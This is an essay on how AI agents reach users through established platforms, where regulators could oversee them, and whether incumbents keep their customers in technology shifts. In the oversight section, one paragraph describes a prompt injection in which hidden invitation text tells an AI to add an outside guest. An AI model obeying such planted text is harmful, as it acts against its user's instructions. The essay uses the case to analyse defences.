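# Frontier AI inside established platforms: who reaches the user, and where oversight can act

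## How AI reaches people, and what makes a platform an oversight point

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A small number of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Much of the public uses these models inside products they already had, such as phone operating systems, web browsers, search engines and messaging services. These products are incumbent platforms, meaning they had very large user bases before generative AI arrived. Their owners can give those users a new AI feature through a software update.

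This raises the commercial question of whether established firms will absorb the new technology and keep their customers, or whether newcomers will displace them. It also raises a regulatory question, which has become more pressing since models began to act as well as answer. An AI agent carries out tasks in other software for a user, such as sending a message, placing an order or changing a booking. If agents do most of this through a few platforms, a regulator might be able to supervise them there. An oversight point is a place between the model and its effects where some party can see what an agent does, stop it, or be legally required to do so. Whether a platform makes a good oversight point depends on which party handles each part of a task, and this is easiest to see by following a single task.

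### One request, from the user to its effects

Suppose a user asks the assistant on her phone to move her meeting to Friday and let the other attendees know. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives names to most of the parties involved. The developer builds the AI system. The deployer runs it and serves it to users. The compute provider supplies the hardware, and the service is the outside system the agent acts on, here a calendar. One company may fill several of these roles or only one. Microsoft, for example, deploys OpenAI's models in its own products without having trained them.

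The earliest decision came weeks before the request, when the user installed the assistant. She probably got it from an app store, whose operator could have refused the app and can still withdraw it. The operator learns nothing about this meeting.

When she speaks, the phone's operating system passes the sound to the assistant if she has let the assistant use the microphone. Similar permissions cover the calendar, contacts and messages. The operating system's developer writes the permission rules, so it can block an assistant from the calendar entirely. In principle it could also record a great deal, since everything on the screen passes through its software. How much it does record depends on design and privacy policy.

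Users talk to the agent in an app or on a web page. This interface is the only place where they can check the agent themselves, for example by approving or rejecting a request to move a meeting to Friday at ten and notify four guests. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues for regulating the interface, partly because users can't see safeguards in model training or system architecture.

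The app sends her words and the relevant calendar entries to a model in a data centre. The model returns a structured command with the event, the new time and the people to notify. Chan and colleagues point out that the deployer sees both the incoming text and the outgoing command by default. The deployer can check the command before it goes out, hold it until the user confirms, or keep a log for later investigation. A filter can check each command without storing anything. The developer has its influence earlier, during training, when it can train the model to request permission before contacting other people. If the developer is a separate company, it may see none of the conversation.

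The cloud host partly determines what the developer sees. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers AI models to other firms through a service called Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *data retention* page describes a setting under which AWS neither writes requests or responses to durable storage nor shares them with the model's provider. Another setting lets AWS keep the data and share it with the provider, and some models are available only under that setting. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page, automated systems may look for breaches of the terms of service, and AWS may store or review inputs and outputs in limited circumstances. So a host can catch some abuse and cut off a customer, but it is poorly placed to tell whether a user wanted a meeting changed.

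The command then reaches the calendar. In Google's version, one request changes the event. Google's *Events* page for software developers explains that a field in that request sets who is notified: all guests, only guests outside Google Calendar, or nobody. If the agent fills in that field wrongly, it may carry out only half of the user's instruction, moving the meeting without telling her colleagues, who may then turn up on the wrong day. Google, as the calendar operator, sees a valid request from an authorised account. It does not see the sentence she spoke and may not know that an agent sent the request.

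Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers for this purpose, labels attached to a request that identify the agent making it and perhaps who runs that agent. A service could then turn away agents that lack some security guarantee. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) finds that existing laws and terms of service already give online platforms and cloud security firms practically unlimited discretion to block agents. Recognising agents is harder, because an agent can skip the calendar's programming interface and click through its web page as a person would.

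These differences in what each party sees matter when something goes wrong. Suppose the meeting invitation contains hidden text telling any AI that reads it to add an outside address to the guest list. This is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in a web page, email or file for an instruction from its user. The calendar's operator would see a normal request to add a guest. The cloud host would see, at most, one exchange among many. The deployer has both the user's words and the resulting command, and could notice that she never asked for a new guest. The user could notice it herself if the confirmation box showed her the full list.

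### The routes to the user

A user can start the same task from different products, and the choice of product determines how many of these roles one company holds. When the user opens the developer's own app or website, such as ChatGPT or Claude, the developer is also the deployer. It sees the whole exchange and can fix both the model and the product. On a phone, though, its app has only the access that the operating system's owner allows.

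A platform's owner can give its built-in assistant a dedicated button and access to other apps. The owner also sets the terms on which rival assistants can have the same, within the limits of laws such as the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platform companies to open up to competitors on fair terms. The built-in assistant may run on the owner's model or another developer's.

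Many people also use a model through another company's product, such as a scheduling tool or a bank's help page. The product's maker pays for access to the model. The user may not know which company trained the model, and the developer may know little about what the product does.

The EU's AI Act divides this chain differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) sets out the roles the Act recognises: the provider of the general-purpose model, the provider of the AI system that incorporates the model, and the deployer, who uses the system under its own authority. "Deployer" can confuse readers of both literatures because its meaning differs between them. If an employer gives its staff a scheduling tool that runs on a rented model, Chan and colleagues would call the tool's maker the deployer, whereas under the Act the maker is the system provider and the employer is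 the deployer.

Knowledge is unevenly spread among these parties. The model's provider generally has the most technical expertise, and some faults, such as a model's tendency to reproduce sensitive training data, are best fixed by the provider. But it cannot fully foresee what will happen once another firm connects the model to particular tools in a particular setting. The firms that know the setting depend on the provider to tell them about the model's limits. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen this gap. The Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed them until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

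A user can also avoid most of these companies by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machine. An agent that runs on such a model at home has no outside deployer or cloud host, but it still has to interact with the calendar.

### Making an intermediary enforce the rules

Long before there were AI agents, lawmakers had to deal with wrongdoers they could not easily reach. One answer was to put a duty on somebody the wrongdoer needs. *Gatekeepers*, by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), is the standard analysis of this strategy. It examines liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, including accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman called these parties gatekeepers, but EU law now uses the word more narrowly for large platform companies that the European Commission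 has designated under the DMA, so "intermediary" is the safer term for his idea.

Pharmacists are a good example outside technology. Pharmacy Times, a trade magazine, described a case in which a woman who had taken hydrocodone, an opioid painkiller, drove into two men repairing a flat tyre, killing one and severely injuring the other. The families sued the driver, two doctors who had prescribed the drug and seven pharmacies, arguing that the pharmacists had kept filling her prescriptions for controlled substances.

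*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such a duty and applies them to the internet. First, the misconduct must be serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoer must fail to deter it. The driver served nine months, but only after a man had died. Second, the intermediary's private reasons to prevent the misconduct must be missing or too weak. A pharmacy earns money on the prescriptions it fills, although professional standards give it a reason to refuse improper ones. Third, the intermediary must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else she can turn. The driver used seven pharmacies, so if one had refused her, she might have gone to another. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce the intermediary to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. A pharmacist knows what his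 own shop has sold, but finding out what a patient bought elsewhere takes time and shared records. Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent people, which in a pharmacy means patients in pain who wait longer for a legitimate prescription.

These conditions are demanding, and some lawyers doubt anyone can show that they hold. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that such a duty makes sense only if combining it with direct liability for the people and firms at fault deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives.

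Early internet law shows how the duty can backfire. In 1991 a US court cleared CompuServe, an online service, of liability for a defamatory newsletter because it believed the service could not screen what subscribers uploaded. In 1995 another court held Prodigy, a competitor that marketed itself as family-oriented and did screen, to the stricter standard of a publisher. Until Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling by statute a year later, a service could reduce its legal risk by not screening. A cloud host that stores no prompts has legitimate privacy reasons, but it also leaves investigators with little evidence.

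Zittrain saw a further difficulty in the case of Grokster, a file-sharing company that closed after losing in the US Supreme Court in 2005. Its software kept working on users' machines because it did not need the company's website. He expected regulators to turn next to the makers of operating systems and security software, who could by then disable other firms' programs remotely. He also urged restraint, arguing that ease of regulation is not in itself a reason to regulate.

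### Four tests

Kraakman's conditions translate fairly directly into tests of a platform that carries agents, except for his requirement that penalties on the wrongdoer be inadequate. That requirement has little to do with the platform, and it also fits agents imperfectly. Sometimes a malicious user or an attacker is responsible for the harm, but often nobody intended it and there is no one to deter.

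Coverage is the share of agent activity that passes through an oversight point. The idea comes from Kraakman's concern with where else a wrongdoer could go. A phone's app store cannot control an agent that runs on a rented server, just as a strict pharmacist cannot stop a customer from buying at the shop across the road.

Visibility is what the party at an oversight point can observe. An intermediary cannot detect misconduct in material it never sees, but monitoring also burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues note that once agents stand in for people in many activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users.

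Power to stop means what the intermediary can block. Kraakman asked whether the intermediary could prevent misconduct reliably. For software, it also matters how selectively it can do so. Withdrawing an app stops every task for all its users, while refusing one calendar change stops only that change. A company that can only withdraw the whole app will probably be slow to do it.

An oversight point is accountable if an outside body can direct and check whoever runs it. Kraakman's conditions partly assume this, since under them the intermediary's own motives are too weak and a legal rule can make up the difference. Platforms need more accountability than these conditions assume. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observes that intermediaries usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. That is true of an honest auditor, but much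 less so of a company that supervises its own assistant on its own operating system. Laidlaw also reports a concern from public law that private firms that take over public tasks are not subject to the norms of professionalism and public service that normally bind public institutions.

The same point can do well on one test and badly on another. The cloud host in the calendar example may handle requests from a great many products but be able to tell little about what those requests mean.

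### Two expectations

Writers on AI governance disagree about what concentrating agents on a few platforms would mean for oversight. Some expect a few platforms to be easier to supervise than thousands of developers. A regulator would have fewer firms to inspect, and those firms have staff, records and a business to lose. They already watch for fraud and abuse for their own reasons, and they can send a correction to every user at once. Zittrain credits intermediaries with letting American law curb the worst online harms without heavy regulation. In other industries, government already makes large firms police their business partners. *The New Gatekeepers* describes rules that require a firm to reserve the right to inspect its partners and to pressure or punish those that break the law, which gives short-staffed regulators "promising tools".

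Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, offers some technical support for this view. He rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models in use, and found that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis at a major provider. He cautions that complete oversight would take more than these available parts. The ratings assume that the company cooperates and that users have low to moderate capability. None of the twenty is adequate against a state-level actor that runs the model itself. Others have proposed that cloud companies check customers' identities as banks do, but such checks suit a large client with a long computing job better than many small automated requests. Cloud companies also have no oversight of models that people run on their own hardware.

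The opposing expectation is that a few platforms can fail everyone at once and can use their control for their own ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that when one model powers many applications, its faults can spread to all of them, and that even separately developed models may share weaknesses. Engineers use the term common-mode failure for a single fault that affects many users or systems at once because they share a component. The report discusses models, but operating systems, update channels and any safeguard that every agent has to pass through are also shared components.

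A platform's self-interest is a concern even when its systems work as intended. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that control over models, cloud services and distribution creates dependencies that smaller firms and even governments find hard to escape. It adds that the existence of another product is a poor remedy for people who cannot in practice switch or obtain a review. *Delegation Rights* (2026) lists fraud prevention, privacy and the load on a platform's systems as legitimate reasons to restrict automated use of an account. A block that serves those purposes may also keep out a competitor's agent, and an outsider may struggle to tell which purpose prompted it. Oversight can also increase market concentration. Chan and colleagues point out that if services admit only agents from certified companies, users will feel pressure to use those companies,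 and an already concentrated market may become more so.

Evidence of concentration cannot decide between the two expectations, because both start from that fact. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread access to AI is automatically safe, and that much depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. Those who want to supervise agents through platforms have to show that an outside body can see into the platforms and give them orders that they follow, while those who would rather spread agents across many suppliers have to show that users would be safer with companies that a regulator may never get round to inspecting.

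## Earlier technology shifts: when established firms kept their customers

Plans to supervise AI agents through today's platforms depend on those platforms keeping their users. The record of established firms in earlier technology shifts is mixed. Digital photography ruined Kodak and Polaroid, although both had invested in it early. Biotechnology made much of the old drug companies' laboratory expertise obsolete, but they benefited from it. Scholars have explained the difference in several ways, which suggest different things to watch in AI.

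### Why established firms lose, and why some do not

The best-known explanation, from Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), starts with the customers. Christensen studied makers of hard disk drives because product generations in that industry are short. In his account, a newcomer's product starts out worse than the standard one on the usual measures and sells only to a niche. The established firm's best customers don't want it, so the firm spends its money on what they do want. The newcomer's product then improves until those customers switch. Wu, Wan and Levinthal (2014), in *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms*, stress that the drive makers in this account had enough research money and ability, but their existing customers drew both towards the established market.

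In a 1990 article, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark explained why established firms struggle when a newcomer arranges a product's parts differently. A company that has made a product for years tends to organise its engineers around the parts, with one team for the battery and another for the screen. The teams get very good at their parts but gradually lose sight of how the parts fit together, so the company can copy a newcomer's individual features more easily than its design. The economist Joshua Gans uses BlackBerry as an example in *The Other Disruption* (2016). By his account, BlackBerry quickly added a touch screen and a better browser after the iPhone appeared in 2007, but to compete properly it would have had to redesign from scratch how it made phones.

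Henderson's evidence came from the machines that align circuit patterns during chip manufacture. According to Gans, that industry had four design changes, and newcomers took more than half the market on average in the first year of each. When an established firm was first with a new design, it gained only 7% on average. Canon was the exception, keeping its share throughout. Its engineers worked in teams that knew several generations of the technology, and it was usually a few years behind its competitors.

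David Teece argued in 1986 that inventors often fail to profit from their inventions because an invention rarely sells by itself. It also needs complementary assets, such as distribution, a trusted brand or repair services, which another firm may own. EMI invented the CAT scanner but lost the market to GE, which had a reputation among hospitals for quality and service. Anyone can buy generic complementary assets on the open market, but specialised ones, which are worth much more with the invention than without it, often take years to build. On this view, an established firm can still prosper after a new technology makes its engineering obsolete, as long as newcomers need its specialised assets.

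### Fonts, steel and medicines

Typesetting is a good test of Teece's idea because the technology changed completely. Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, used data on the industry from 1886 to 1990. For about 60 years, typesetting machines cast letters from molten metal. A photographic process began replacing the metal in 1949, followed by cathode ray tubes and, in 1976, lasers. Wu and colleagues report two of Tripsas's findings that count against the idea that established firms fail for lack of effort. In interviews, managers and engineers indicated that established firms had invested at least as much as newcomers, but the established firms' machines were technically inferior in each new generation.

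Fonts protected the established typesetting firms. Newspapers and publishers depended on particular typefaces for their look, and a customer who wanted Helvetica had to get it from Mergenthaler Linotype, which owned the trademark on the name. The newcomer Photon had no stock of typefaces. According to the Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *Typographer's View of Phototypesetting*, it had to adapt its competitors' designs whenever it went beyond the classics. Tripsas said in an interview for Convergence's *How Firms Adapt To Technology* that the font libraries were hard to replicate and gave their owners time to adapt.

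Fonts gave established firms only time, and the three firms that owned them fared differently. Intertype was first to market with a photographic machine, which it made by attaching the new process to its existing design. Mergenthaler failed at its first attempt, then hired people who knew the new technology, combined them with an existing team and took ten years to produce a machine. Gans credits Mergenthaler's long dominance to this redesign as well as to its fonts. So even this case calls for some of Henderson and Clark's explanation as well as Teece's. Digital typesetting eventually separated fonts from the machines that printed them, a change that *New Faces* (1999), a thesis on type design, takes as its starting point. Mergenthaler then stopped making machines and earned its income from licensing its fonts.

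A single industry could be a special case. Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, compared four industries over 26 years. In each, a new technology had made the established firms' research and production skills largely obsolete, but the industries differed in what newcomers needed to reach customers.

| Industry | New technology | What newcomers needed in order to sell | Alliances per year after the shift |
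|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Personal computer | Generic: retailers and resellers | 5 |
| Steel | Electric arc furnace | Generic: independent steel resellers | 6 |
| Medicines | Biotechnology | Specialised: clinical trials expertise, drug sales forces | 78 |
| Telecoms | Mobile phones | Specialised: switching networks | 53 |

Established steel firms were exposed because their assets were generic. New "mini-mills" melted scrap in electric furnaces and sold through existing resellers. They went from nothing to half of US steel sales in 30 years, and many of the old integrated mills went bankrupt. In medicine, the start-up Genentech developed a genetically engineered insulin, but Eli Lilly took it through clinical trials and sold it. Rothaermel and Hill report broad support for their prediction that established firms as a group decline in industries like steel and improve in industries like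 medicine.

Four industries is a small sample, and regulation could also explain the pattern. Both of the industries where established firms did well were heavily regulated. A biotech start-up needed a partner who could get a drug approved, and a mobile operator needed a licence to use the airwaves. A new computer maker needed no comparable approval to sell its machines. It is also easier to call an asset specialised once you know that its owner survived. In 1981 a forecaster might well have expected IBM's brand and sales force to protect it in personal computers. IBM's PC set the industry standard, but the profits and influence shifted to Compaq, Intel and Microsoft.

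Established firms often absorb new technology through a deal. Gans, Matt Marx and David Hsu studied more than 50 years of start-ups in automatic speech recognition. Newcomers introduced most of the technologies that fitted Christensen's pattern, but typically ended up cooperating with established firms or selling to them. Vlingo, for instance, launched its own speech app in 2010 mainly to convince mobile companies to license its technology.

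### Why the disk-drive makers moved late

Across four changes in disk size, only about half of the established disk-drive firms ever moved to the new size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. Christensen attributed this to the established firms' customers. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tested whether ordinary self-interest could explain it.

A firm that already sells the old drives has a reason to wait, because each new drive it sells may replace the sale of an old one, which economists call cannibalisation. But moving early can also discourage newcomers from entering, and the change may cost the firm more or less than it would cost a newcomer. Igami (2013), an earlier version of the same study, explains how he separated these forces. He estimated how readily buyers would swap 5.25-inch drives for 3.5-inch ones during the shift between 1981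 and 1998, and used this to calculate the profits available with any given number of competitors. He then searched for the costs of switching that would best explain which firms entered, switched or left. The resulting model of the industry let him remove one force at a time and see how the gap between established firms and newcomers changed.

In the published version, cannibalisation explains at least 57% of the gap. Removing either of the other two forces in the 2013 simulations widened the gap, so both had been pushing established firms to move sooner. Established firms' estimated cost of switching was less than half the newcomers' cost of entering, 1.99 against 4.60 in the model's units. Igami warns that the newcomers' figure includes the expense of setting up in the industry, and that newcomers may have been better at the innovation. The model also suggests that waiting was risky. An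 established firm's yearly chance of switching peaked at 37% around 1988 and then fell to 1%, because a dozen firms were already making the new drives and one more would have earned too little.

This does not refute Christensen, because Igami studied two sizes of drive that were both used in desktop computers. In this case the old customers did want the new product, so Christensen's mechanism could have little effect. The model also assumes that every firm correctly foresees demand and costs, so its results would look much the same whether a firm's managers had misread the market or were protecting its sales.

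### Microsoft's browser and Microsoft's phones

Microsoft went through two technology shifts in fifteen years, winning the first and losing the second, although it began both from roughly the same position, with Windows on the great majority of personal computers.

Netscape released its web browser in late 1994, and soon most people on the web used it. Microsoft licensed code from a smaller company, Spyglass, released Internet Explorer in August 1995 and supplied it free with Windows. The third version, a year later, was close to Netscape's in quality. By the end of 1998 the two browsers had roughly equal shares, and a few years later Microsoft had over 90%. Downloading a browser over a telephone line was slow, so a copy already on the computer had an advantage. Microsoft also offered AOL, the largest American internet provider, a place on the Windows desktop. In exchange, AOL made Internet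 Explorer its standard browser, and it kept to the deal even after agreeing to buy Netscape.

Microsoft also used contracts to block Netscape's other routes to users. In 2001 a US appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by stopping PC makers from removing its browser and partly through exclusive deals with internet providers. The court did not object to Microsoft giving the browser away for free. It is hard to say how much of Microsoft's victory over Netscape came from the contracts and how much from preinstallation and a better product, because all three came at the same time.

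Igami's forces fit this case well. Microsoft had no browser sales to cannibalise. It had a strong reason to move early because it feared that programmers would write software for the browser and make Windows unnecessary. After beating Netscape, Microsoft let five years pass between Internet Explorer 6 and 7. Google's Chrome, launched in 2008, overtook Internet Explorer within about four years, although every Windows computer still came with Microsoft's browser.

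Microsoft was selling software for phones by 2002, five years before the iPhone, and in 2007 that software ran on about a tenth of the world's smartphones. But little of what made Windows strong on computers carried over to phones. People bought phones from mobile operators, over whom Microsoft had no special leverage. Programs written for Windows did not run on phones. Microsoft also charged phone makers for its system, while Google gave Android away and earned its money from search advertising.

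The PC business may also have led Microsoft to make the wrong phone. Microsoft's early phones had a Start menu and often a stylus, like a small PC. Wu and colleagues argue that a firm's complementary assets affect which version of a new technology it chooses, as well as how much it gains. NCR, which made mechanical cash registers, bought an early computer company in 1953 and had it redesign a machine to use decimal arithmetic. An engineer recalled that "when you talked about a binary machine, you scared our salesmen." Polaroid was spending 42% of its research money on digital imaging by 1989, but Tripsas told Convergence that its managers would not sell a digital camera until it could produce an instant print, because Polaroid made its money from prints.

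Microsoft started again with Windows Phone in late 2010, three years after the iPhone. By then developers were writing for Apple and Android. Microsoft joined forces with Nokia in 2011. Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) later recommended roughly this approach, arguing that established firms should cooperate against newcomers when a new technology replaces their manufacturing, distribution and sales. Windows Phone never got much beyond 3% of worldwide sales. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off $7.6 billion on it the next year. Bill Gates later blamed the distraction of the antitrust case. That may be part of the reason, but Microsoft's position in PCs would have been of limited use in phones even without the distraction.

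### Old moats and a reply

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply Teece's framework to generative AI. In their view, patents offer little protection against copying, and although firms can keep their models' parameters and training methods secret, staff who change jobs will gradually spread the knowledge. They therefore do not expect patents or secrecy to keep innovative newcomers out for long. But control of complementary assets could keep them out, so they predict a concentrated market in which newcomers mostly build applications on a few firms' models, much as app developers build on a few firms' phones.

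The paper's medical precedent is synthetic insulin, which Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than two decades after their formulation patents expired, thanks to brand, distribution and related assets. Publishing a technology therefore need not produce competition. The paper describes some hope of a single large company giving its models away for its own reasons, and names Meta as a candidate, though one unlikely to stay committed.

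The six assets they list for AI are computing infrastructure, the capacity to run finished models for many users, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and the data that users generate, which can improve a model. The list does not include being already installed on a billion phones. A newcomer with enough money can acquire all six assets without owning an operating system or a search engine, and the authors count pioneering AI firms among those that might entrench themselves. Their argument could therefore be right about concentration and still leave open whether the platform's owner or a company like OpenAI ends up with the user.

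Gans, whose own book had argued that complementary assets protect established firms from disruption, accepts the framework in his reply but doubts that anyone can tell yet which assets will matter. He recalls that in the 1990s he and many others were sure telecom companies would be the winners from the internet, because they owned the last stretch of line into people's homes. Regulators worked hard to open those lines to competitors, but by the time they had largely succeeded, nobody thought of the telecoms as winners any more. The main winner was Google, which had not existed when people began worrying about the telecoms. He argues that Google won by solving the internet's biggest problem, that people could not find anything. Yahoo had seen the same problem but wanted to keep visitors on its own site, because it made its money there. Gans does not claim to know what AI's biggest problem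 is.

The telecoms in Rothaermel and Hill's study did well out of mobile phones, but much the same firms missed most of the profits in the shift that brought Google. In both cases the newcomer's traffic had to cross their networks. A mobile operator needed an agreement with them to connect its calls, and could not cheaply build a substitute. Google did not need their permission to be found, and they had little say in which search engine a customer used. Influencing that choice was worth much more than carrying the traffic.

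Gans's example also has a weakness as evidence against Azoulay and colleagues. The telecoms lost out while regulators were forcing them to share their lines, so it doesn't show what they would have done without that requirement. And they kept their customers, who went on paying for the connection while Google made a fortune from services delivered over it. Gans is asking who captures most of the value from a new technology, not whether established firms keep their users. Keeping users may matter more for oversight, since a company with modest profits can still see and block a great deal.

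His rule that the winner solves the biggest problem does poorly in some of the other cases. Netscape made the web easy to use before Microsoft did, but lost. Newcomers in typesetting built better machines, but Mergenthaler outlasted many of them. The rule works better for phones and for Chrome, where the established firm had little hold over the customer or had stopped improving its product. Azoulay and colleagues' argument fits insulin, fonts and the first browser contest, but a forecaster who applied it to Microsoft's position in 2002 could easily have predicted, wrongly, that Windows would take over phones.

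### What to check in AI

Established firms are likely to absorb a new technology when newcomers can't reach customers without something those firms control. In AI, this dependence can be measured. If most of a newcomer's users go to its own app or website, a platform's preinstalled assistant is a weak barrier. If newcomers pay for placement, or supply models for sale under a platform's name, they probably need the platform. The number of such deals is also informative, as it was in the four industries Rothaermel and Hill studied.

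The asset has to keep its value after the technology changes, a condition Microsoft's phone business did not meet. An operating system's owner is in a strong position while agents need the apps, accounts and permissions on the user's device. That position weakens if people start giving tasks to agents that run on rented servers or on another company's new device.

The established firm must also have an adequate product before customers form new habits. The stronger its hold on them, the longer it has. Mergenthaler could take ten years, while Microsoft needed a decent browser within about two. Comparing built-in assistants with the best independent ones at each release would show whether a platform is catching up. If a platform stays behind for years and still keeps its users, its hold on them must be unusually strong.

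If a company's new product cannibalises sales of its existing one, the loss will show up in its accounts. A search company that earns its money from ads has reason to hesitate to release an assistant that answers without showing any. If it releases the assistant widely and accepts lower revenue per question, it is behaving unlike half of the disk-drive makers.

Finally, the law has to let the firm use its advantage, and the timing of a ruling can matter as much as its content. The appeals court ruled against Microsoft's contracts in 2001, after Netscape had lost most of its users.

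## Google, Microsoft and OpenAI: does owning the platform win the users?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free website, with no operating system, browser or search engine of its own. Google and Microsoft each had all three. Microsoft put an OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, and Google opened a chatbot called Bard, later renamed Gemini, to the public that March. Owning a platform has not been enough for either company to overtake ChatGPT, which has more users than any other assistant. But Google has kept its search users and built an assistant with a billion users.

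### What each user figure counts

The companies' own figures look closer than they are because each company counts something different. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a "collective" total of 1.2 billion weekly users, which could include people who use only OpenAI products other than ChatGPT. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, relaying a Bloomberg report in early December, gives ChatGPT alone slightly over 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of whom pay.

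Google publishes monthly figures. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that the Gemini app grew from 650 million users in autumn 2025 to more than a billion a year later. Within Search, Google has separate counts for AI Overviews, the summaries above its results, and AI Mode, in which the user converses with the search engine. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), gave the AI Mode figure in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* quotes him on AI Overviews. Microsoft gave investors the Copilot figure below in October 2025.

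| Product | Users | Period | Who counts as a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 1.2 billion (December 2026) | Week | People who use ChatGPT |
| Gemini app | over 1 billion (October 2026) | Month | People who use Google's assistant app |
| AI Mode | over 1 billion (July 2026) | Month | People who hold a conversation in Google Search |
| AI Overviews | over 2.5 billion (2026) | Month | People who get an AI summary with their search results |
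| Copilot | over 150 million (October 2025) | Month | People who use any of Microsoft's Copilots, at home or at work |

The table compares ChatGPT's weekly users with Gemini's monthly users. ChatGPT's monthly audience must be at least as large as its weekly one, and is probably a good deal larger, because it also includes people who used ChatGPT that month but not that week. Its real lead over Gemini is therefore likely to be more than the 200 million shown.

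The AI Overviews figure of 2.5 billion is even less comparable, because a person can be counted just by looking up how long to boil an egg. Searchers used to have to choose AI Mode, but by July Google had joined it with AI Overviews into what Pichai calls "one seamless Search experience". Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, describes ordinary Search merging with them too. It will be increasingly hard to tell from Google's figures how many people wanted an AI answer.

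Having a large audience also doesn't mean that most of those people use a strong model. According to Rijo, people with free Gemini accounts lost access to Flash and Pro from 9 October and could use only Flash-Lite. Google then offered a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, to paying consumers only. Google's parent company, Alphabet, does not publish the number of subscribers, but most of the Gemini app's billion users probably do not have Google's best models.

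Outside estimates of Gemini's use are lower than Google's own. InternetUA's *Частка ChatGPT на ринку ШІ вперше опустилася нижче 50%* (2026) cites estimates by the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users around the end of May, Gemini 662 million and Anthropic's Claude 245 million. Google reported 950 million for Gemini in July. A few weeks' growth is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 300 million. Sensor Tower may miss some of the ways people reach Gemini on an Android phone, or Google may count very light use.

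### Which assistants people use

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people directly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter do so daily. Pew's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that in the same survey, carried out in February, 44% said they ever use ChatGPT, against 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot, 14% for Meta AI and 6% for Claude. Meta AI trails ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot even though Meta has put it inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The survey may understate the use of built-in assistants, though, since people who tap a button in an app they already use may not remember the assistant's name.

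Usage data show a faster shift. The measurement firm Comscore follows a panel of 500,000 to a million people who have agreed to share their activity. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* that ChatGPT's share of the panel's prompts fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30% and Claude's from 2% to 11%. Rijo notes that these are US figures covering seven assistants, and that Comscore gave no margins of error.

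Gemini gained thirteen points, as expected if owning a platform wins users. But Claude gained nine points even though Anthropic has no operating system, browser or search engine. Some of ChatGPT's lost share went to a platform owner and some to another newcomer.

ChatGPT did not shrink either. Sensor Tower put its share of the assistant market at 46.4% at the end of May, according to *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026). Dividing each assistant's user count by its share gives about 2.4 billion, so the shares seem to be fractions of the assistants' combined user counts, which include someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini twice. ChatGPT's share therefore falls whenever one of its users tries a second assistant, even if she uses ChatGPT as much as before. The trackers also disagree on when the share fell. Apptopia, a competitor of Sensor Tower, put ChatGPT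 at 45.3% of the app market by early 2026, down from 69.1% in January 2025, according to *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026).

By the companies' own counts, ChatGPT and Gemini have each grown by about a third since the start of 2026, ChatGPT from 900 million weekly users and Gemini from 750 million monthly users. Gemini's larger share of prompts probably comes mostly from people using it more often. Pichai said in July that Gemini's daily users had tripled in a year, much faster than its monthly users have grown.

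### Defaults, and the search ruling

A platform's owner can preinstall its assistant on every device and make it the default, the one that responds when the user presses a button or types in the search bar. Economists have measured the effect of defaults most carefully in web search. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with more than two thousand American desktop users, tracking their searches through a browser extension. They made one group of Google users choose between search engines, offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks, and changed a third group's default to Bing but left people free to change it back.

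Making people choose a search engine raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points, so the effort of switching was not what kept most of them on Google. But 33% of the users who accepted payment to try Bing wanted to keep using it afterwards, which suggests that they had underrated it. Many people whose default was switched to Bing never changed it back, which Allcott and colleagues attribute to inattention. They estimate that if people judged Bing's quality correctly and faced no obstacles to choosing it, its market share would rise by 15 percentage points and consumers would be better off by about $6 each a year.

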